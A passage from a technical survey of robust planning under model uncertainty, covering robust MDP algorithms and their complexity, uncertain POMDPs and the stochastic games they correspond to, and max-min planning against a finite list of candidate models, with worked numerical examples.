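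Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. When the algorithm stops, the values are within ε of the correct ones, and the worst-case return of the resulting policy is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the planner wants a policy within 0.01 of the optimum, Grand-Clément's bound on the number of rounds is about 100 for γ = 0.9 and about 1,450 for γ = 0.99. Value iteration for an ordinary MDP has the same bound, so the extra computation in the robust case comes entirely from the inner problems.

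Robust policy iteration works on the policy directly:

1. Start from any deterministic policy π.
2. Compute its worst-case values by solving nature's MDP.
3. With these values as v, solve the inner problem for every state-action pair, and switch in each state to the action with the highest worst-case average. Keep the current action if it is among the best.
4. Stop if no action changed. Otherwise return to step 2.

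A round of policy iteration takes much more computation than a round of value iteration, because step 2 solves an entire MDP. The error is again multiplied by at most γ in each round. Its advantage is that under (s,a)-rectangularity, policy iteration ends with an exactly optimal policy after finitely many rounds.

Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, bound the number of rounds with a short argument that Ye had developed for ordinary MDPs. Let v* be the optimal robust values, and let an action's gap in state s be how far its worst-case average, computed with v*, falls short of v*(s). Optimal actions have a gap of zero. Suppose that g > 0 is the largest gap among the actions that the current policy uses. The policy's value is then at least g too low in the state where it uses that action, and at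 most g/(1 − γ) too low in any state. After h more rounds, the shortfall is at most γʰg/(1 − γ), which is less than g/2 once γʰ < (1 − γ)/2. Any policy that still used the action would have a shortfall of at least g in that state, so the algorithm has permanently dropped the action.

The algorithm thus eliminates at least one suboptimal action every h rounds. With A state-action pairs and S states, at most A − S actions are suboptimal, so the algorithm needs at most (A − S)h rounds. For 100 states with five actions each and γ = 0.9, h is 29 and the bound is 11,600 rounds, although there are 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. For γ = 0.99, h is 528 and the bound rises to 211,200.

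Measured iteration counts are much lower. In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets*, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) ran robust policy iteration in exact arithmetic on five benchmarks with up to 256 states, using L1 and L∞ balls. With a discount factor of 0.5, the count stayed in the low double digits on four standard benchmarks (a grid world, inventory control, machine replacement and randomly generated MDPs). On the fifth, a chain built to be slow, the count grew in proportion to the number of states. Other discount factors produced similar trends. The problems were small, but the results suggest that the worst-case bound is a poor guide to running time.

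### How hard exact planning is

The bound on rounds alone does not show that the whole algorithm is fast, because each round requires solving nature's MDP, where nature may have infinitely many actions. Theorists aim for a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and constraints, no matter how many digits the probabilities and rewards have. Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor.

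*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) gave the first strongly polynomial bound for robust MDPs. Asadi and colleagues then improved the bound for L∞ balls and proved one for L1 balls. Their argument uses the greedy solution of the inner problem, in which each probability, with at most one exception, equals its estimate, differs from it by a fixed amount, or is 0 or 1. The cumulative differences between nature's current choice and its best one are therefore sums of a limited collection of fixed numbers, and for n states they can take only about n log n different orders of magnitude. Policy iteration repeatedly halves the most important of these differences, so it soon exhausts the possible orders of magnitude. At a fixed discount factor, evaluating a policy takes on the order of n³ log² n rounds, compared with n⁴ log² n in the earlier paper. Zhong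 and Ye further tightened the bounds on the number of operations and extended the results to general intervals, Wasserstein balls and weighted L1 balls, in which errors in some transitions count more toward the budget than errors in others.

Other Lₚ balls are harder to solve exactly. When the next states are worth 10, 4 and 0, a Euclidean (L2) ball of radius 0.1 around the nominal distribution (0.65, 0.2, 0.15) gives a worst-case average of 7.3 − 0.1 · √(152/3) ≈ 6.59, which contains a square root even though the inputs are all simple fractions. In a larger problem, the value of a state can be a sum of many such roots. Asadi and colleagues prove that for every whole number p above 1, deciding whether a value reaches a threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of p-th roots with a whole number. How hard this comparison is for square roots has been an open question since 1976, and nobody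 has shown even that it belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. Value iteration can still easily approximate the values for Euclidean balls to any fixed precision.

Polytopes avoid irrational numbers under (s,a)-rectangularity, but a polytope described by inequalities can have exponentially many corners. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, showed that evaluating a fixed deterministic policy still takes only polynomial time. Requiring that v(s) not exceed the average under any p in the polytope gives infinitely many inequalities. Linear programming duality replaces them with a few inequalities in additional variables, so one linear program finds the worst-case values of all states. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given threshold is therefore in NP,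 since the policy itself serves as the proof. Combined with the bound on rounds, the result also implies that robust policy iteration runs in polynomial time for these sets when the discount factor is fixed.

Finding the best policy with a single linear program is harder. For an ordinary MDP, the planner minimises Σ v(s) subject to v(s) being at least the value of every action. In the robust version, p is also unknown, so the constraint multiplies p by v and is no longer linear. Reversing the inequality requires v(s) to be no more than the worst-case value of at least one action, which generally makes the feasible region non-convex. Grand-Clément gives an exact linear program, but it has a separate block of variables for every deterministic policy.

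Zhong and Ye instead wrote the steps of robust policy iteration as one linear program. Each block of variables represents one round, and the objective weights earlier rounds so heavily that the solver must complete them correctly before later rounds count. The final block contains the optimal values and all optimal stationary policies. The program has polynomial size when the discount factor is fixed, but it would encode about 14,500 rounds in the example with 100 states, five actions and γ = 0.9, so its main use is theoretical.

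Zhong and Ye proved that any linear program can be rewritten as a robust MDP with a fixed discount factor. A strongly polynomial algorithm for all polytopes would therefore also solve linear programming in strongly polynomial time, which was an open problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* reports that OpenAI solved this problem in 2026. Since Zhong and Ye can also construct their linear program in strongly polynomial time, combining the two results gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for every (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP with polytopes and a fixed discount factor.

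The restriction to a fixed discount factor matters because the bound on policy iteration grows with the effective horizon. A discount factor of 0.999999 takes only six decimal digits to write down, but it makes that horizon a million periods. If γ is part of the input, no polynomial algorithm is known. Suilen and Pérez show that such an algorithm would also give one for parity games, in which two players move a token around a graph forever and the winner depends on the highest number that keeps recurring. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question.

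With s-rectangular polytopes, irrational numbers appear again, even at a fixed discount factor. Zhong and Ye give an instance with rational inputs whose optimal value and only optimal policy are both irrational, so no linear program with rational coefficients can produce them directly. Suilen and Pérez show that the threshold problem for these sets is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, though perhaps in exponential time.

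### Robust MDPs as stochastic games

A robust MDP whose uncertainty sets are (s,a)-rectangular polytopes can be written as a turn-based stochastic game, in which the agent chooses the action in some states, an opponent chooses in the others, and chance determines the next state. The opponent is nature. After the agent takes action a in state s, play passes to a new state in which nature picks a corner of U(s, a), and the next state is drawn from the distribution at that corner. Corners are enough because nature minimises a linear function, which always has a minimum at one of them.

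The conversion also works in reverse. The agent's states in the game become states without uncertainty. Each of the opponent's states becomes a state with one action, whose uncertainty set is the set of all mixtures of the opponent's options.

Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, prove that the two models are equivalent for discounted, total and long-run average reward, and they extend the result to games with hidden states. Their conversion preserves the whole distribution of rewards up to a constant rescaling, so it also works for an agent that cares about the variance or the average of its worst outcomes. However, they assume a list of each polytope's corners. For intervals this list can be exponentially long, as in the example with 184,756 corners, so algorithms for games do not automatically give efficient algorithms for interval MDPs.

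The equivalence has discouraging consequences for objectives without discounting. Linear programming finds the best total or long-run average reward for ordinary MDPs in polynomial time, but Latha and colleagues show that for robust MDPs both objectives are at least as hard as simple stochastic games. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) defines these as games whose payoff depends only on which terminal position, if any, the players reach. The threshold problem for expected long-run average reward lies in both NP and coNP, so "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs. The problem is therefore unlikely to be among the hardest in NP, but this does not provide a fast algorithm.

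According to Latha and colleagues, it was still an open question in the autumn of 2026 whether simple stochastic games have a polynomial-time algorithm. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) tightens the bound for a randomised algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than an exponential. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games with a Fixed Number of Random Positions* (2026) handles games of long-run average reward in which random moves occur at only a fixed number of positions. The same paper also cites a deterministic quasi-polynomial algorithm for stochastic mean-payoff games, meaning that its running time grows roughly like n raised to a power of log n, much slower than an exponential but faster than any polynomial. This algorithm also applies to simple stochastic games, which are a special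 case of mean-payoff games.

Robust planning is easier when the discount factor is fixed. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that the game version of policy iteration is then strongly polynomial, and Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026) improved the best bound by a logarithmic factor. A planner who cares about average reward could therefore solve the discounted problem with γ close to 1, but the running-time bound grows as γ approaches 1.

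Under s-rectangularity, both players in the corresponding game move at the same time. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) found small games of this kind on which the Filar–Tolwinski algorithm, long considered a promising method, loops forever, although the original paper included a proof that it reaches the optimum. Their replacement, residual conditioned policy iteration, always converges. In their experiments, it was several orders of magnitude faster than other algorithms with that guarantee.

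### Policy gradients

The methods so far assume that the planner can compute every update exactly. Policy-gradient methods instead improve the action probabilities in small steps, which makes them suitable for learning from samples. In *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, Li, Lan and Zhao (2022) show how rare rewards can make a policy fragile. Going right gives an immediate reward of 1, while going left leads down a long corridor to a reward with a discounted value of 1.01. A planner who trusts the model goes left. But if each step in the corridor has a 1 percent risk of ending in a dead end that the model omits, the value of going left over 99 such steps is only 1.01 · 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37. Li, Lan and Zhao suspect that rare rewards of this kind are one reason policies from reinforcement learning often fail outside their training environment.

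Their method, robust policy mirror descent, repeats three steps. It finds the model that is worst for the current policy. Under that model, it computes Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It then shifts probability towards actions with high Q. One version of the update is

new π(a | s) = c · π(a | s) · exp(ηQ(s, a)),

where η is the step size and c makes the probabilities sum to one. With a very large η, nearly all the probability goes to the best action, and the method approaches robust policy iteration.

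The worst-case return is not concave in the policy, and it has kinks where the worst-case model changes. Li, Lan and Zhao prove that the policy gradient method still comes within ε of the optimum after a number of iterations proportional to log(1/ε), provided that the step size increases over time. Value iteration converges at the same rate on a small, known model. The gradient method's advantage is that it also works when the agent can only sample transitions from the nominal environment, where it needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a constant step size, it needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples.

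### Continuous states

A robot arm or a drone has infinitely many states, so a planner cannot store one value for each. Planners usually approximate the value function with a formula that has a limited number of adjustable weights, and refit it after every Bellman update. For robust problems, this method can fail even when the formula is linear. The robust Bellman operator shrinks the largest error over all states, while the fitting step controls the average squared error. Alternating the two steps may not shrink either error, and the weights can grow without limit.

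*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions that earlier work imposed to prevent this. One requires that no model in the uncertainty set make any transition more than 1/γ times as likely as the nominal model does. With γ = 0.99, an event with a nominal probability of 10 percent could then have a probability of at most 10.1 percent, so the condition rules out almost any realistic uncertainty.

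Their own method restricts the shape of the set instead of its size. The planner supplies K simulators, for example inventory models for low, normal and peak demand. In each state, nature chooses a weighted mixture of their transition probabilities. Nature's inner problem then has only K unknown weights, however many states there are, and the method can estimate what it needs by sampling from the simulators. It alternates between evaluating the current policy against nature by sampling and improving the policy with approximate policy iteration.

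Li, Hu and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² samples are enough to find a policy within ε of the optimum, plus an error that depends on how well the chosen formula can represent the values. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary MDPs already require this many samples. The method's memory use does not depend on the number of states. Like the rates for mirror descent, these are worst-case rates that leave out constants, which could decide which method is faster on a particular robot or warehouse.

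## Hidden states: what nature knows and when it commits

Algorithms for robust MDPs compute one worst case for each state, so the agent must know which state it is in. In an uncertain POMDP, the agent receives only observations instead of the state itself, and it knows only that the transition and observation probabilities lie in an uncertainty set.

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition that describes the uncertainty set with variables. An assignment u gives every variable a number, which fixes all the transition probabilities. The uncertainty set contains the permitted assignments. One variable can appear in several transitions, so the definition covers both rectangular and non-rectangular sets.

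In this definition, each state fully determines its observation. The definition still covers noisy sensors, because the state can include the sensor reading. Suppose a machine develops a fault with probability q, where q lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and a sensor is right 80 percent of the time. The model then has four possible next states: faulty with an alarm (probability 0.8q), faulty without one (0.2q), working with an alarm (0.2(1 − q)) and working without one (0.8(1 − q)). The agent sees only whether there is an alarm. If the sensor's accuracy were also uncertain, it would be a second variable in these transition probabilities.

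### Why one belief is not enough

The belief update requires the transition probabilities, which in an uncertain POMDP depend on nature's choice u, and the agent does not see u. If the alarm sounds and q is 0.3, the probability of a fault is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. If q is 0.7, it is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90. The agent therefore knows only that the probability lies between 0.63 and 0.90 after an alarm, and between 0.10 and 0.37 without one.

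Keeping the whole set of possible beliefs and planning for the worst one can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis and always trusts the sensor. Its expected reward is then 0.8, whatever q is. But under the worst belief after either an alarm or silence, the diagnosis is right with probability 0.63, so a planner that takes the worst belief after each reading values the policy at only that much. If a perfect inspection reduced the reward by 0.3, this planner would choose to inspect and end up with 0.7, although trusting the sensor guarantees an expected reward of 0.8.

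This is a mistake because the two worst cases need different models. An alarm is least trustworthy when q = 0.3 and silence is least trustworthy when q = 0.7, but nature picked a single q before the sensor gave its reading, so both cases cannot hold at once. A set of beliefs does not record which choice of nature produced which belief, so the planner has to reason about nature's whole policy. Bovy and colleagues note that Nakao, Jiang and Shen (2021) avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can observe nature's earlier choices. The agent then needs only a single belief, but few real agents learn the exact probabilities behind the last transition.

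Observations also give information about q. An alarm has probability 0.38 if q = 0.3 and 0.62 if q = 0.7. If the same q governs a hundred machines, the number of alarms gives a good idea of its value, but if q can change from one machine to the next, past alarms give no information about the next machine.

### When nature's choices become fixed

Bovy and colleagues call this property stickiness. A stickiness function specifies whether each variable's current value becomes permanent, given what nature has just observed and what the agent has just done. Zero stickiness gives dynamic uncertainty, in which nature may choose every variable again at every step, while full stickiness gives static uncertainty, in which nature's first choice is permanent.

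Their example is a delivery drone that is uncertain about its chances of reaching neighbouring locations. If the cause is a dented blade, the drone drifts with an unknown but constant probability, so full stickiness fits. If the cause is wind, the probabilities change during the flight, so zero stickiness fits better. Other cases fall in between. For example, a city might try out different positions for the monitors that guard its no-fly zones before settling on one arrangement. The drone's risk of detection can change until then, but not afterwards.

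In an ordinary (s,a)-rectangular MDP, static and dynamic uncertainty give the same optimal value. Bovy and colleagues prove that this is no longer true when states are hidden, even with (s,a)-rectangular sets. Their counterexample amounts to the following game. A fair coin decides which of two signals both players see. After the first signal, the hidden state is X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. After the second signal, it is certainly Y. The agent then chooses a or b:

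- In X, action a pays 200 with probability p, and action b pays 100 with probability 1 − p.
- In Y, action b pays 200 with probability q, and action a pays 100 with probability 1 − q.

Nature chooses p and q separately, each between 0.1 and 0.9.

After the first signal, the agent does best by playing a with probability 1/3. This makes p irrelevant, and the first signal contributes 31⅔ + 5q to the expected payoff, which nature minimizes by making q as low as possible. After the second signal, playing a with probability 2/3 contributes 33⅓ whatever q is. If nature can choose again after seeing the signal, the agent cannot do better than these two rules together, which guarantee 31⅔ + 0.5 + 33⅓ = 65½.

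If nature must fix q before the signal, the agent can do better by playing action a slightly more often after the second signal, with probability 7/10, so that this signal contributes 35 − 5q. A low q then hurts the agent after the first signal but helps it by the same amount after the second, so the total is 66⅔ for every q. The table shows what each policy guarantees.

| Probability of a after the second signal | Nature fixes q in advance | Nature chooses q after the signal |
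|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 65½ | 65½ |
| 7/10 | 66⅔ | 62⅔ |

The policy that is better when q is fixed is therefore worse when q can change. The two optimal values differ by less than 2 percent, but the example was only meant to prove that they can differ.

The two kinds of uncertainty lead to different results because the agent uses memory. State Y has a single variable q, but the agent's behavior there depends on the signal it remembers. Nature's best q therefore also depends on the signal, and nature can exploit this if it can choose q again. In an (s,a)-rectangular MDP, the agent has an optimal memoryless policy. Under this policy, it behaves the same way on every visit to a state, so nature has no reason to change its choice.

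Partial stickiness can give a third value. Under what Bovy and colleagues call observation-based stickiness, a variable becomes fixed once nature's latest observation and the agent's action imply that it might have influenced a transition. In an extended version of the example, the optimal value is about 74.0 if nature commits at the start, 71.9 with observation-based stickiness and 70.8 if it never commits.

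A planner who does not know which kind of stickiness applies can assume zero stickiness. As Suilen (2026) notes in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, this gives a conservative lower bound. A nature that can change its choice can also keep it, so it can do at least as much harm as one that must commit.

### Who moves first and what nature sees

The order of play within a step also matters. Suppose action a yields a reward of 300 with probability p and action b yields 300 with probability 1 − p, with p between 0.1 and 0.9. If the agent moves first, nature sees the action before picking p. It picks p = 0.1 for a and p = 0.9 for b, so the agent's expected reward is only 30. If nature moves first, the agent can toss a fair coin between a and b, which gives an expected reward of 150 for every p.

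This example from Bovy and colleagues has no hidden states. The difference arises because one variable governs both actions, so the uncertainty set is not (s,a)-rectangular. If each action had its own probability, nature could set both to their worst values in advance and would gain nothing from seeing the action. The same reasoning applies to every (s,a)-rectangular set under dynamic uncertainty.

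The order can also matter when a variable links the same action in different states. In another of their examples, action a gives a reward of 300 with probability p in the first state. If the agent takes b instead, it may reach a second state, where a gives a reward of 100 with probability 1 − p. Nature chooses p once and cannot change it. If nature moves first, it faces a trade-off, because a low p makes action a worse for the agent in the first state but better in the second. If nature moves after seeing the agent take b, it can choose a high p. The optimal value is 40 if the agent moves first and about 51.4 if nature does.

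Finally, the planner must decide what nature can observe. In Bovy and colleagues' definition, each player receives private observations and both receive public ones. Nature always remembers its own choices and the agent's past actions, but it need not see the true state. Giving nature more information can only lower the agent's guaranteed value. In the most pessimistic version, therefore, nature sees the state, moves second and never commits.

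These assumptions should follow from the source of the uncertainty. Wind changes over time but does not react to the drone's latest steering command, which suggests zero stickiness with nature moving first. None of the six earlier solution methods that Bovy and colleagues classified uses that combination. Four, including Osogami's, combine zero stickiness with the agent moving first, and two combine full stickiness with nature moving first. The choice is not always deliberate. Saghafian (2018) defines the problem with one fixed but unknown model, but its algorithm solves the version in which nature moves second and can change its choice at every step.

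### Translating the problem into a game

Bovy and colleagues make all these assumptions explicit by translating an uncertain POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game, which is a turn-based stochastic game in which each player sees only its own observations. When the agent moves first, each step of the original problem becomes two turns:

1. The game is in a position that consists of the true state s and a record of the variables that nature has already fixed. At the start the record is empty. Both players receive their observations of s.
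2. The agent chooses an action a and earns its reward. The game moves to a new position that also contains a, which nature can see.
3. Nature chooses a complete assignment u that agrees with the record.
4. Chance draws the next state from the transition probabilities that u specifies. The stickiness function determines which values from u enter the record, and the game returns to step 1.

If nature moves first, it chooses u, which the agent cannot see. The position then includes u until the agent's action determines which of u's probabilities apply.

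Every history and every policy in the uncertain POMDP corresponds to exactly one in the game. Corresponding pairs of policies yield the same expected reward, so solving the game solves the original problem.

The record also explains why stickiness changes the value. For the drone in the wind, the record stays empty. Nature has infinitely many choices at each turn, but they all lead to the same positions with different probabilities. If the agent moves first, a problem with 10 states and 4 actions becomes a game with 10 + 40 = 50 positions. For the drone with the dented blade, nature's first choice of drift probability stays in the record permanently. Drifts of 0.10 and 0.11 therefore lead to separate positions, and the game has infinitely many positions even though nature makes only one real choice.

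### Does the game have an equilibrium?

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In a game with opposing goals, it implies that the max-min value equals the min-max value:

sup over π of [ inf over θ of V(π, θ) ] = inf over θ of [ sup over π of V(π, θ) ],

where π is the agent's policy, θ is nature's policy and V is the agent's expected reward. The agent then loses nothing by having to choose its policy before nature does. This concerns the choice of whole policies and is separate from the order of moves within a step.

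The standard existence theorems do not apply directly, because nature can choose from infinitely many assignments, but Bovy and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for every finite horizon. They first replace the belief with a larger summary, which tracks the possible histories of both players together with nature's policy. They then let each player randomise once, at the start, over complete deterministic plans, and show that this gives the same values as randomising at every step. With a finite horizon, the agent has only finitely many such plans, while nature has infinitely many. A 1986 theorem by López and Vercher guarantees an equilibrium in games of this kind, so the agent always has an optimal max-min policy.

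Bovy and colleagues left the infinite-horizon discounted case open, and Suilen still listed it among the open problems in May 2026. However, the finite-horizon theorem implies that the two values are equal in this case too. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after the first 1,000 steps are together worth less than 0.005, whatever the players do, so stopping the game there changes each value by less than 0.005. By the theorem, the two values are equal in the shortened game (a step counter in the state can build the discounting into the rewards), so they differ by less than 0.01 in the full game. Stopping later makes this bound arbitrarily small, so the two values must be equal. But this does not prove that nature has a policy that attains this value, which an equilibrium requires.

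An equilibrium result exists for a related model, the state-adversarial MDP. Its transition probabilities are known, but an adversary who sees the true state chooses what the agent observes from a finite list of states close to the true one. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) states that these games have an equilibrium under discounting for every given starting distribution. It also proves that in some of them no single policy is optimal for all starting distributions, even if the agent remembers everything it has observed, whereas in a rectangular robust MDP one policy is optimal from every state. The equilibrium result relies on both players having finite sets of options, so it does not settle the question for uncertain POMDPs in general.

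### Equivalence in both directions

Bovy and colleagues' translation shows that games are at least as expressive as uncertain POMDPs. Two papers from 2026 show the converse for (s,a)-rectangular polytopes under dynamic uncertainty. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) covers logical goals, such as reaching a target, avoiding a bad state or returning to a charging point infinitely often. The other, Latha and colleagues' paper on reward objectives, which also established the equivalence for visible states, covers finite-horizon, discounted, total and long-run average reward.

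The translation into a game is simpler with polytopes, because nature only needs to choose among the corners. For the machine with a fault probability between 0.3 and 0.7, nature chooses either 0.3 or 0.7. It can produce any value in between by randomising, for example 0.5 by tossing a fair coin. The resulting game is finite. Each step becomes two turns, so the discount factor per turn must be the square root of the original. For example, 0.81 becomes 0.9.

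The reverse translation starts from a game in which the two players alternate. As with visible states, nature takes the opponent's role, but here it also receives the opponent's observations. The reward in the game may depend on which option the opponent took, while the reward in the POMDP depends only on the state, the agent's action and the next state. The translation therefore records the option in a label on the next state. Neither player can see the label, so it gives them no information.

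Because both translations are efficient, uncertain POMDPs of this kind are essentially as hard to solve as games with hidden information. An algorithm for either problem also solves the other through the translation, and impossibility results for one apply to both. The results do not cover the drone with the dented blade, because nature must choose the drone's drift probability once and never change it.

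### What algorithms can decide

The basic computational question is whether the agent can guarantee an expected reward above a given threshold. According to Latha and colleagues, the answer depends mainly on the horizon.

With a finite horizon, the question is decidable. The agent's policy is then a finite list of probabilities, one for each action after each possible history, and so is nature's. The expected reward is a polynomial in these probabilities. The question becomes whether the agent has a list that keeps the polynomial above the threshold whatever list nature chooses, and a procedure due to Alfred Tarski decides all statements of this type about real numbers. The procedure is impractical here, because two possible observations per step give more than a million observation histories after 20 steps. The problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory.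 For ordinary POMDPs, it can itself be solved with polynomial memory, but nobody knows whether this is also true for uncertain POMDPs.

For total or long-run average reward over an infinite horizon, it is undecidable whether the agent can exceed a given threshold, even in an ordinary POMDP. The proof turns a simple computer program into a POMDP in which the agent can exceed the threshold exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that decided this would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The POMDP has only one observation, so the agent learns nothing as it acts.

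Discounted reward lies between these cases. An algorithm can approximate the optimal value to any precision by solving the problem for a long enough finite horizon. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the first 100 steps determine the value to within 0.0003. Whether the value exceeds a given threshold is still undecidable, however, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. If the value exceeds the threshold, a close enough approximation will confirm it, but if the two are equal, no approximation can rule out a slightly higher value. An approximation would be good enough for most applications, since a difference of a billionth in the guaranteed value rarely matters to a planner, so the main obstacle is the time needed to compute it.

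For logical goals, the difficulty also depends on who sees the state. The table gives the results Latha and colleagues derive from their equivalence and from known results about games. "EXPTIME-complete" means that an algorithm can solve the problem in exponential time and no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

| Can the agent guarantee that it will… | Both players see the state | Only nature sees the state | Neither player fully sees the state |
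|---|---|---|---|
| avoid a bad state with probability 1? | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| reach a target with probability 1? | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | open |
| reach a target with probability as close to 1 as desired? | linear time | undecidable | undecidable |
| reach a target, or avoid a bad state, with at least a given probability? | in NP and coNP | undecidable | undecidable |

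Whether an agent can avoid a bad state with certainty remains decidable because the exact probabilities do not matter. The agent only needs to track which states are possible, and n states have finitely many subsets (2ⁿ). Once the question involves a probability such as 0.95, the agent's whole belief matters, and there are infinitely many beliefs.

The open entry in the table corresponds to a well-known open problem about games. A planner can work around it by assuming that nature sees the state. If the agent can reach the target with probability 1 against this better-informed opponent, it can also do so against one that sees less. If it cannot, the original question remains unresolved.

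## Planning against a finite list of candidate models

Sometimes the plausible models form a list. Several ecologists may each have a model of how an endangered bird responds to protection measures, or a robot may have one of three known motor faults. A multi-environment MDP consists of n models that share their states and actions but may differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. The models in a multi-environment POMDP also share a set of possible observations, and their observation probabilities may differ. One model is true throughout, and nobody assigns probabilities to the candidates. The agent looks for a policy that attains

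max over π of [ min over i of Vᵢ(π) ],

where Vᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π in model i.

The uncertainty is static, and the set is not rectangular, because nature cannot combine one ecologist's probabilities in one state with a colleague's in the next. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) points out that most robust algorithms rely on rectangularity, which makes them unsuitable or too cautious here. It also warns that the experts must express rewards on the same scale. Otherwise the max-min policy optimizes for whichever model happens to produce the lowest numbers.

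### Finding out which model is true

Since the model never changes, anything the agent learns about it stays useful, so an action that yields no reward can still be worth taking for what it reveals. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) illustrates this with a card game. A deck holds either two copies of card 1 and one of card 2, or the reverse. The player can draw cards with replacement before guessing which card is in the majority.

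A player who guesses by tossing a coin wins with probability 1/2, whichever deck is in play. Drawing once and naming that card wins with probability 2/3, and naming the majority of three draws wins with probability 20/27, or about 0.74. With enough draws, the probability gets as close to 1 as desired but never reaches it, because any series of draws can be misleading. If nature could swap the decks before every draw and before the guess, no policy could guarantee a win probability above 1/2.

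The player needs memory to use the draws, even though only the deck's composition is hidden. Similarly, in the three-state example, one visit to s₀ reveals whether p is 0 or 1, so an agent that chooses its first action by tossing a coin and remembers where it led can guarantee a return of 4.29.

### The least favourable prior

A variant of the card game shows how to find the best worst-case value. Deck A has two copies of card 1 and one of card 2, deck B has one copy of card 1 and three of card 2, and the player gets a single draw. The table gives the probability of winning for the three sensible deterministic policies.

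| Policy | Deck A | Deck B |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess A | 1 | 0 |
| Always guess B | 0 | 1 |
| Guess A after card 1 and B after card 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Following the draw guarantees a win probability of at least 2/3. The player can do slightly better by following the draw with probability 12/13 and guessing A regardless of the draw with probability 1/13. This wins with probability 9/13, or about 0.692, for either deck.

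No policy guarantees a higher probability of winning than 9/13. Suppose the player faces deck A with probability 9/13 and deck B otherwise, and knows this probability. Always guessing A then wins with probability 9/13, always guessing B with 4/13, and following the draw with (9/13)(2/3) + (4/13)(3/4) = 9/13. Since no policy wins with probability above 9/13 on average over the two decks, none can exceed 9/13 with each deck.

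The same holds for any finite list of models and any finite horizon:

max over π of [ min over i of Vᵢ(π) ] = min over w of [ max over π of Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(π) ].

Here w is a weighting of the models, that is, n non-negative numbers that sum to one. The right-hand bracket is the return that a Bayesian planner with the prior w would expect from the best policy. The best worst-case value is thus the lowest Bayes-optimal value over all priors, and a prior that attains it is a least favourable prior. The proof has four steps:

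1. For a given policy, the worst weighting is as bad as the worst model, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest term. The left-hand side therefore does not change if nature picks a weighting instead of a model.
2. As in other finite-horizon problems, the agent can do all its randomising at the start, by drawing one of finitely many deterministic policies. The average return is linear in the probabilities of this draw and also linear in w.
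3. For such a game, von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places.
4. Once w is fixed, some deterministic policy does as well as any randomised one, so what remains is an ordinary Bayesian planning problem.

*Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) studied worst-case priors over MDPs. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proved the identity for finite lists of MDPs. Bordais and Raskin proved it for infinite-horizon goals such as reaching a target, with an infimum over priors in place of the minimum.

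With two models, one can draw the identity as a graph. Each deterministic policy is a straight line that shows its average return as the weight on deck A goes from 0 to 1. The Bayes-optimal value is the highest of these lines at each point, so it forms a convex curve whose lowest point is at the least favourable prior. In the card game, the lines for "always guess A" and "follow the draw" cross there. One line rises and the other falls, and the max-min player mixes the two policies so that the slopes cancel.

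The least favourable prior depends only on the returns, so it doesn't indicate which model is likely to be true. A policy that is Bayes-optimal for this prior is also not necessarily robust. For example, always guessing A is Bayes-optimal at 9/13, but it always loses with deck B.

Another difficulty, raised by Kleine Buening and colleagues, is that nature may choose a prior under which no policy can earn anything. If the list included a rigged deck with which every guess loses, the least favourable prior would put all its weight on that deck. The max-min value would then be 0, and every policy would attain it, including policies that play badly with decks A and B. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore concentrate on regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the true model.

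When the agent can win with certainty, the choice of prior does not matter as long as every model has some weight. Bordais and Raskin show that, under any such prior, a policy's average probability of winning is 1 exactly when it wins with probability 1 in every model. A small average probability of failure also limits the probability of failure in each model. If every model has a weight of at least 0.1 and the average probability of failure is 0.001, the policy fails with probability at most 0.01 in each model.

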